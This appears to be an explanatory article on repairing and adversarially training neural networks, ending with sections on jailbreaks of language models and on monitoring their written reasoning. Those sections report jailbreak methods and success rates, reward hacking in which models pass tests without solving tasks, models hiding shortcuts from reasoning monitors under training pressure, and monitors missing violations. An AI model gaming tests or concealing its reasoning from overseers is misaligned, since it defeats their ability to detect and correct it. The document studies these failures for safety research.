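| Even a linear model | Even a bounded interval | Any one | No |

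The positive results assume linear conditions on the output and are proved by counting corners. A linear function on a box takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst counterexample can always be chosen to be a corner. Once retraining has added a constraint at a corner, that corner cannot be a counterexample again. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so the loop ends by the 33rd search. The same argument works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases.

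For linear models, the argument also makes the loop unnecessary, because one can impose the constraints at all the corners from the start. Boetius and colleagues tried this direct method on small linear models that predict where a number sits in a sorted list. It met the specification in 72% of cases, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided methods, which they limited to two and five rounds. The direct method finds a solution whenever one exists, so no parameters could have made the remaining 28% of the models meet the specification.

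With a neural network, the worst input can be anywhere in the set and can move each time the parameters change, so there is no fixed list of corners to check.

### A loop that never ends

The simplest example of a loop that runs forever uses the model f(x) = θ − x, with a single parameter θ. The specification requires f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and J(θ) = |θ|, so training pushes θ toward zero. The correct repair is θ = 1.

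Training starts without constraints and sets θ = 0. Every x above 0 is now a counterexample, and a verifier that may return any of them could return x = 1/6. Retraining raises θ to exactly 1/6, because a larger value would increase J. The verifier could then return 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N. Each point is a real counterexample when the verifier returns it, and retraining repairs it, but θ only rises towards 1/2 and never gets near 1. A verifier that returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, would end the loop after one repair.

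If the input set is unbounded, retraining on counterexamples can fail to reach a correct repair even when the verifier always returns a worst counterexample. Boetius and colleagues construct a network with one parameter θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The training objective J(θ) = ReLU(−θ) is smallest when θ is zero or positive. For any such θ, every x at or above θ is a worst counterexample, since both outputs are zero there. Retraining can repair that counterexample by raising θ to x + 1, but the verifier can then return an even larger x. Each such step moves θ further from the correct repair, θ = −1.

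Requiring a positive safety margin would rule out the first example. Suppose retraining must achieve a margin of at least 0.1 at every old counterexample, and the margin of every network in the loop changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. A new counterexample has a negative margin, so it must be more than 0.01 away from all the old ones. Only finitely many points that far apart fit into a bounded set, so the loop must end if each retraining succeeds. With five inputs that each range from −1 to 1, however, this argument only guarantees that the loop ends within about 330 billion rounds. It also requires a single limit on the rate of change for all the networks that retraining might produce, which ordinary training does not enforce.

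### Why results from program synthesis do not carry over

The loop resembles an older method for writing computer programs automatically, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A synthesiser proposes a program that works on a few inputs, a checker looks for an input on which it fails, and the synthesiser adds that input to the list the next program must work on. If the program has finitely many possible inputs, the process must end, because each proposed program already works on the old counterexamples and any new one must be different. For example, a program that takes a single 8-bit number can go through at most 256 counterexamples.

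Boetius and colleagues point out that this argument does not apply to the infinite input sets in neural network specifications. On a computer, the number of possible inputs is finite because numbers are stored with finite precision, but even five 32-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or more than 10⁴⁸. A guarantee that the loop ends within that many rounds would have no practical value.

### How repair works out in practice

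The experimental results are much more favourable than the theoretical ones. Boetius and colleagues repaired ACAS Xu networks that violated φ2, with a limit of three hours per network. All 34 repairs succeeded when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample. When it searched for the worst counterexample, 28 succeeded and six ran out of time. The repaired networks agreed with the originals on about 99.5% of a large grid of inputs that excluded the counterexamples.

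They also repaired a small classifier of handwritten digits in 50 tasks, each of which required local robustness around 25 images. Repair succeeded in all 50 tasks with the verifier that stopped early and in 48 with the one that looked for the worst counterexample. On both problems, using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took more time than it saved. Repairs failed because time ran out or because retraining could not fix the counterexamples already found, and none of the failed repairs showed signs of an endless loop.

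An attack can speed up the loop if a verifier takes over once the attack stops finding counterexamples. On the digit classifier, starting with PGD was the fastest approach in 70% of the tasks. On the ACAS Xu networks, PGD generally found none, although the verifier showed that counterexamples existed. A loop that relied on PGD alone would usually have stopped immediately and left the violations in place.

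These successes involve small networks and narrow specifications. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that robustness around 25 images is too limited to be useful in practice. Larger networks are harder to verify and retrain. In the comparison by You and colleagues, which did not require proofs, one method corrected over 70% of an 8-layer digit classifier's errors but only 2.62% of those of a 69-layer network for small photographs.

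Because verification takes so much computation, it is also wasteful to learn from only one counterexample per round. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, address this with a training loop for controllers that learn by trial and error. In each round, the verifier searches for the strictest version of a property that the current network satisfies. If the output must stay above 0, for example, the verifier might prove that it stays above −5, and after more training that it stays above −2. The gap between the proven and required bounds helps set the penalties for the next round. Training stops only when the network has converged and the verifier has proved every property.

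### Repairs that come with a proof

Other methods build the guarantee into the repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network to separate the two roles of a weight. The first copy determines which neurons are on, and the second computes the output. The repair changes only one layer of the second copy, so for any given input, the output depends linearly on the changed weights. Finding the smallest change that corrects a list of inputs is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

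This approach can also repair a whole region. Because the network is piecewise linear, the method can divide the region into pieces on which the network is linear and list their corners. A linear condition on the output that holds at every corner of a piece holds everywhere on that piece. The repair can cover infinitely many inputs, such as all the images on the line between a clear picture of a digit and a foggy one. But listing the pieces is practical only for one- or two-dimensional regions, and the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs.

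*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, which adds a small patch network to correct the output on the flat piece that contains a failing input. The patch can make the full system harder to verify. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues applied REASSURE to a cruise controller. The repair added 2,350 parameters, and their verifier did not support the new architecture, so it could not check the result.

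*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds instead of individual counterexamples. Its specification requires a classifier to make the same decision for everyone in a set of people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender or age. Earlier methods retrained on pairs of such people, which left other combinations unchecked. The new method, ProF, computes intervals that contain the last hidden layer's values for everyone in the set, and trains the network to narrow them. A constraint solver then adjusts the final layer until bounds on the output prove that the decision is the same for the whole set.

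The proof covers only the sets around the inputs chosen for repair. In tests on four full datasets, ProF removed an average of 95.93% of the unfairness, compared with 71.44% for the best earlier method, but the proof does not guarantee that result.

Kresse and colleagues return to a finite problem, which again guarantees that the process ends. Their method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that divide a system's possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. A verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. If this set includes a dangerous state, ReachECO searches for different actions that avoid it. It goes back to earlier time steps if necessary, since a car that is already too close to an obstacle may be unable to brake in time. Because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps, the search must end, either with a verified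 controller or with the result "unknown".

In the cruise control test, the controller had to avoid hitting the car in front. When given the set of states where a collision was already unavoidable, ReachECO repaired and certified five controllers in about 2 seconds each and changed the action in 8.2% of the cells. A loop of verification and retraining also succeeded on such controllers, but took about 25 seconds and changed the action in 96.9% of the cells.

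In another test, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 runs, yet the verifier could not certify its controller. ReachECO obtained a certificate after changing 39 cells. Some of those cells may have contained rare dangers that the runs missed, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. All the tested systems have few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues consider systems with more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

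## Adversarial training and what its loss does not show

Retraining on counterexamples is practical when a network has one specification to meet and a few dozen violations to repair. An image classifier has a separate local robustness specification for each training image, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Each change to the weights can also change which input near each image is worst. Adversarial training therefore switches between searching and training much more often. It runs a short attack on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to correct the result, and runs a new attack the next time it uses that example.

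Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

S(x) is the set of allowed inputs around x, for example all images within ε of x in every pixel. In this min-max problem, the inner maximum is the worst-case loss over S(x), and the outer minimisation is ordinary training applied to that loss.

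A low enough value of the inner maximum would prove local robustness. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss at an example is below log 2, or about 0.69, then the sum of exp(sᵢ − s_y) over the other classes is below 1 throughout the set, so every other class scores lower than the correct one. But nobody can compute this maximum efficiently for a large network, so adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds. A loss below log 2 at that input proves only that the network classifies that input correctly.

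### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Each training step went as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set, by adding a random amount between −8 and 8 to each of the image's 3,072 numbers.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every number by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
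3. Project back into the allowed set, by resetting any number that is more than 8 from its original value to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final image, using the original label, and adjust the weights to lower the loss there.

Suppose one number in the original image is 100, so it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 105. If the gradient is positive each time, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because, when each pixel has its own limit, moving every pixel by the full step raises a linear function the fastest. Training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual because each of the seven attack steps requires a gradient, as does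 the weight update.

The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which image is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks. They report that the loss fell steadily during training anyway, but they measured it at the points PGD found rather than at the true maximum.

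The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after standard training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version. A network for handwritten digits had 93.2% accuracy under one run of a 40-step attack, but 89.3% under the best of 20 runs of 100 steps each. The network was the same in both tests, so the drop of almost four points came entirely from the stronger attack.

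### A low loss can come from a weak attack

The adversarial loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can be low either because the network is safe or because the attack missed the bad inputs. Here is a network on which an attack usually misses them:

f(x) = 0.1 − 30·ReLU(x − 0.50) + 60·ReLU(x − 0.51) − 30·ReLU(x − 0.52)

The input x ranges from −1 to 1. The margin f(x) is 0.1 everywhere except in a V-shaped dip between x = 0.50 and x = 0.52, where it falls to −0.2, so the network violates its specification. But an attack that starts outside the dip never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

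The dip is 0.02 wide in an interval of length 2, so a random start lands in it 1% of the time. With 20 independent starts, the chance that at least one lands in it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 starts. If the loss is −f(x), an attack that misses the dip finds a loss of −0.1, while the true worst-case loss is 0.2.

The attack may fail even if it starts inside the dip. Each step in the CIFAR-10 recipe is a quarter of the radius. The equivalent step here is 0.25, which carries the attack out of the dip and onto the flat part, where it stops.

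Adversarial training has some protection against a dip like this because it picks a new random start each time it revisits an example. Over 300 passes through the data, it would probably land in the dip at least once. But for a network with more inputs, the chance of this shrinks very quickly, for the same reason that covering a set with sample points becomes impractical.

Mądry and colleagues looked for such hidden maxima in real networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.003% of starting points around each image lead to a much higher loss. They conclude that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find anything much worse, but accept that isolated maxima could exist. This is reassuring about an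 attacker who uses similar methods, but much less useful for a specification, which a single isolated input can violate.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The dip above was put there by hand, but training can also create such shapes, because hiding bad inputs from the attack lowers the adversarial loss just as well as removing them. The clearest cases involve attacks with a single step, which researchers use to save computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full radius at once:

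x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

FGSM's single step normally lands on a corner of the allowed set, without evaluating the inputs along the way. Suppose the margin is 0.1 at the original image, −0.2 halfway to the corner, and 0.1 again at the corner. FGSM steps in the right direction but jumps over the dip and finds a margin of 0.1. PGD with steps of a quarter of the radius would reach the lowest point in two steps.

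*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) calls this outcome a "degenerate" minimum of the training problem. In its experiments, training weakened the attack itself, so that when FGSM attacked the trained networks, it produced images that even undefended networks classified easily. This suggests that the trained networks had not simply memorised FGSM's images.

This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can appear suddenly during training. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe how accuracy under PGD quickly drops to about 0% while accuracy under the single-step attack remains high. The training loss alone does not reveal the failure.

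Adding randomness to FGSM helps at smaller perturbation sizes but can fail at larger ones. One method starts FGSM from a random point and lengthens its step to 1.25 times the radius. A later method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to twice the radius and skips the projection. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At the three smaller perturbation sizes, N-FGSM's adversarial accuracy was within about a point of PGD's. At the largest, it collapsed to 0.00%, while PGD's was 4.13%. Adding a penalty designed to prevent the collapse raised the single-step method's accuracy to 3.46%.

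### Masked gradients

Attacks with many steps can also fail if the gradient does not point towards bad inputs. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen unintentionally. In a two-class classifier, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability that the network gives the wrong class. This probability is 1/(1 + exp(lead)), where the lead is the correct class's score minus the other's. With a lead of 5, it is about 0.007. If training multiplies all the scores by 100, the predicted classes stay the same, but the lead becomes 500 and the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

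Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, made PGD much more effective.

Other defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sort them into three types and give a way round each:

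- **Shattered gradients** come from operations that have no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the filter as usual but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
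- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop on each image. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs, such as a single-step attack beating an attack with many steps, or random sampling finding counterexamples that a gradient attack misses. Another is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the changes, when it could replace the image completely. These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them does not show that an attack is strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every kind of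 masking.

### Defences that fell to adapted attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand attackers with this knowledge but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partially defeated the seventh. The defence by Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masked gradients. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was 47%, consistent with the original claims.

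Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, although almost all had already been through such tests. Most added no robustness. The 13 were chosen to illustrate different strategies, so they are not a random sample, but they had all passed peer review.

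The original tests often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. Tiny changes to the image then alter which neurons are active, which makes the gradient useless for guiding an attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing such defences with attacks that need only the network's outputs.

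They also found a problem specific to adversarial training. Many papers combined it with a new defence and reported that the combination was more robust than either alone. In many of these cases, the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, because the new defence had weakened the attack used in training and the network never learned to resist stronger ones.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The true number is probably higher, because researchers seldom publish an attack that defeats only one defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini and colleagues tested this by asking AI agents to attack 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent succeeded against 21%. That result, from early 2025, is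 too old to show what current agents can do.

### Standard sets of attacks

Testing every new defence by hand takes expert time, and the results depend on who does it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD. They start with a step of twice the radius and halve it when progress slows, going back to the best point found so far. Halving the step helps when a fixed step would be too large for a narrow dip, though an attack still has to land close enough to the dip to detect it. One version also replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs.

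Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares classifiers using AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, explain that the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation loops when classifying an image, because adaptive attacks have often defeated them and testing them properly takes much more work. As a result, all competitive entries rely on adversarial training. These rules make the figures far more comparable than those of the 2010s, but a high score still means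 only that these four attacks failed.

### Current adversarial accuracy

The table compares the most robust networks on RobustBench, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), with the best results from Huang and colleagues. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark and radius | Most robust on RobustBench | Huang and colleagues |
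|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 95.13% / 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 69.95% / 37.43% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 76.30% / 56.42% |

The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the 2026 results from Huang and colleagues did not set new records for robustness. Still, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 at the same radius, and it was measured with a tougher test. But AutoAttack still finds a counterexample for about 20% of the test images that the leading network classifies correctly when unaltered.

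Much of the progress came from extra training data. In a second kind of overfitting, the adversarial loss keeps falling on the training images while robustness on new images gets worse. So even a perfect attack during training would not show how robust the network is on other examples. Huang and colleagues describe training on large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the most effective remedy so far. With one million synthetic images, a standard network reached 63.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and with 20 million and longer training it reached 67.31%. A similar network without synthetic images reached 55.27%. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations, which usually added less than one percentage point to the gain from synthetic images.

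Accuracy under attack is much higher at smaller radii. At 2/255, the best CIFAR-10 network from Huang and colleagues was 91.74% accurate, about three and a half points below its accuracy on unaltered images. But robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to others. When the attack was limited by the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, up to 0.5) instead of by the change to each pixel, the same network scored 73.68%, compared with 87.28% for the best network on RobustBench's leaderboard for that kind of change.

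Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy. Bunzel compared RobustBench networks with published results for the same architectures after standard training. For the per-pixel radii in the table, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are approximate because the published results came from different training recipes. Bunzel points out that papers on robustness rarely report this comparison, which makes it hard for anyone choosing a network to tell how much accuracy they would lose in exchange for robustness.

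## Repeated adversarial training in Go programs and language models

Verification requires an exact specification, and for many strong AI systems nobody can write one. For example, no formula separates harmful text from harmless text. People can often still recognise a failure, so they can repeatedly find failures and train the system on them, but they cannot prove that none remain.

### Christiano's argument about worst-case performance

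In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, because a single failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. His goal was a model that may make ordinary mistakes but never produces an output that an overseer would judge catastrophic. He was mainly concerned with what he called malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. He also assumed that the overseer is considerably more capable than the model, which may be hard to arrange.

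Christiano names three routes to this goal. The first is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophes, but some failures may remain however long the search lasts. He gives the example of a search that takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A year of searching would find about 24 failures, and ten times as much computing power would find only three or four more. Systems in use would meet far more situations than the search could cover.

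The second route is verification, which is difficult because modern networks are large and there is no specification to check them against. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, and proving that the fast model never produces an output that the slow one would reject. Someone would still have to make the slow model trustworthy. Another idea is to let the adversary search a larger space of "attacks" that includes impossible ones, if that space is easier to search exhaustively. Verifiers use relaxations for the same reason.

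The third route is transparency, which means examining a network's internal computations to predict when it would fail. Christiano's reason for hope is that training can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data, so a malign failure would have to use computations that researchers can observe during training. He considered all three routes very difficult but saw no convincing reason to rule any out.

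### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The board game Go is a good setting for testing the first route because the rules determine exactly who has won, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. There is still no simple specification to verify. A program can't be required to win every game, because one side loses even with perfect play. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether a program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, and how much computation an attacker needs to beat it.

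They started from a weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In 2023, several of the same researchers had trained an adversary that beat a KataGo network in 97% of games, although it plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo incorrectly evaluates how vulnerable the ring is. Human players can learn to use this attack and to defend against it.

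Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, starts a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions containing such rings. The second was repeated training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, to see whether the old design had caused the weakness.

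They then trained new adversaries against each defended program, which could query its network but could not see its weights. The table shows how often the adversaries won. "Visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
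| The same program | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on positions from the two attacks above | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

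All of the defences failed. The nine rounds taught the final program to beat all eight earlier adversaries in the series, but the separately trained adversary, which never played against the intermediate versions, still found a way to win. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that differed in size, position or the stones inside. Humans find these differences subtle and no harder to handle, but KataGo's defence against one variation did not reliably work against others.

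Adversarial training made attacks harder when the defended program searched deeply. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and training the adversary further barely helped. But at 256 visits, it needed less training to win most games than the original adversary had needed against the undefended KataGo.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Since defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. They suggest finding varied attacks faster and training a program against a population of different opponents. Their results don't rule out either approach, but nine rounds were too few even in a game with exact rules.

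### A filter for injuries in stories

With language, people may have to judge whether a failure has even occurred. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that Christiano had proposed, which used a deliberately simple task. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second, smaller model acted as a filter and had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. An injury that the filter let through counted as a "catastrophe".

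Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first trained the filter on labelled story excerpts, then carried out three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter failed to recognise. In the second, a language model paraphrased these examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the filter still missed. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements. People labelled the examples from every round before the team trained the filter on them.

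The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures were also somewhat less blatant. For example, the final filter missed a sentence that only implied a father's death, whereas the original had missed a remark that a character had lost his only hand. Attacks on the final filter worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed. Network repair, by contrast, often introduces new errors.

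But these times measure only how hard the task was for the contractors. When the researchers used the tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

In a test on ordinary text, the filter missed two of 2,447 injurious examples before adversarial training and two after it. With two misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence, so the test was too small to reveal any change in rarer failures. Ziegler and colleagues describe the work as exploratory. The filter had only 304 million parameters, and they expected a larger model to do substantially better but still misunderstand some things that humans understand.

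### Attacks on recent language models

Current models are much larger, and developers now test them against automated attacks. Most of these are jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. For the two families used against all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The rate for Fable 5.1, the newest model, was about three times that of its predecessor, Fable 5.

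The models blocked nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's answers over repeated attempts. This resembles the Go results, where training stopped known attacks but not an adversary that could keep learning.

Fixed disguises still work on some other models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models and found that disguised requests were the most successful kind of attack overall and sometimes worked against every model. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The ranking of the models also changed with how the researchers measured success, so small differences between published rates may mean little.

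Companies report improvements on related tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of test cases, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* on the Italian news site Punto Informatico. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, in Financial Express, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Astra also triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

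These figures reflect many kinds of safety training combined with filters and monitors, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. They show that the combined defences can make successful attacks rare without eliminating them. A low success rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.7%, 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

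### When training removes the warning sign

Training on detected failures creates a further problem if the model can change what the detector relies on without changing its own behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another AI model, to catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task to score well without doing what the developers intended. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

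It is tempting to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* analyses this by separating the reward for the final output from the reward for the reasoning text. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, that honest work passes 60% of the time, and that a shortcut always passes. If mentioning a shortcut costs 0.5 points, the average rewards are:

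- 0.6 for honest work
- 0.5 for a shortcut that the reasoning mentions
- 1 for a shortcut that the reasoning leaves out

The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, but silent cheating still gets the highest reward. Removing that incentive would require detecting the shortcut in the output itself.

Google found this pattern when it analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's full safety report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

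If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the text caused the change. The run was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

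OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported a similar result. Penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on written reasoning. Google also avoids training directly against its monitors, according to a passage from its report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*.

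Christiano had anticipated a version of this problem in 2018. He warned that if people repeatedly trained a network on failures they found by looking inside it, they might remove the ones they could understand and leave the rest. If transparency tools revealed a potential catastrophe, he thought it better to treat it as a near miss and rethink the project than to train the failure away and continue.

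More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator would have to be robust to this training, since otherwise training could lower the estimate without making the model safer. ARC has not yet built such an estimator for full-sized models.

### Where lower failure rates and monitoring may suffice

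Many uses of AI don't need a guarantee. If mistakes are easy to correct, a low failure rate and a monitor that catches most failures may be enough. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses 19% of the failures. About one task in 5,000 would end in an undetected failure, which might be acceptable for drafting emails.

Ziegler and colleagues set the injury filter to block anything with even a slight risk, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones, because the story generator could produce another sentence when one was blocked. The same caution would reduce quality more in a task with few acceptable answers.

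The 19% in the example comes from a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in the Brazilian magazine Exame's article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the model's actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible justification may have made the violations look acceptable. The number of records is not public, and in other studies reading the reasoning helped monitors.

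AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Multiplying the two failure rates, as in the example above, assumes that the monitor is no worse at catching the failures the model is most likely to make. If both tend to misjudge the same situations, the combined failure rate will be higher than this product.

Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. Financial Express reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases at one range of lengths, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

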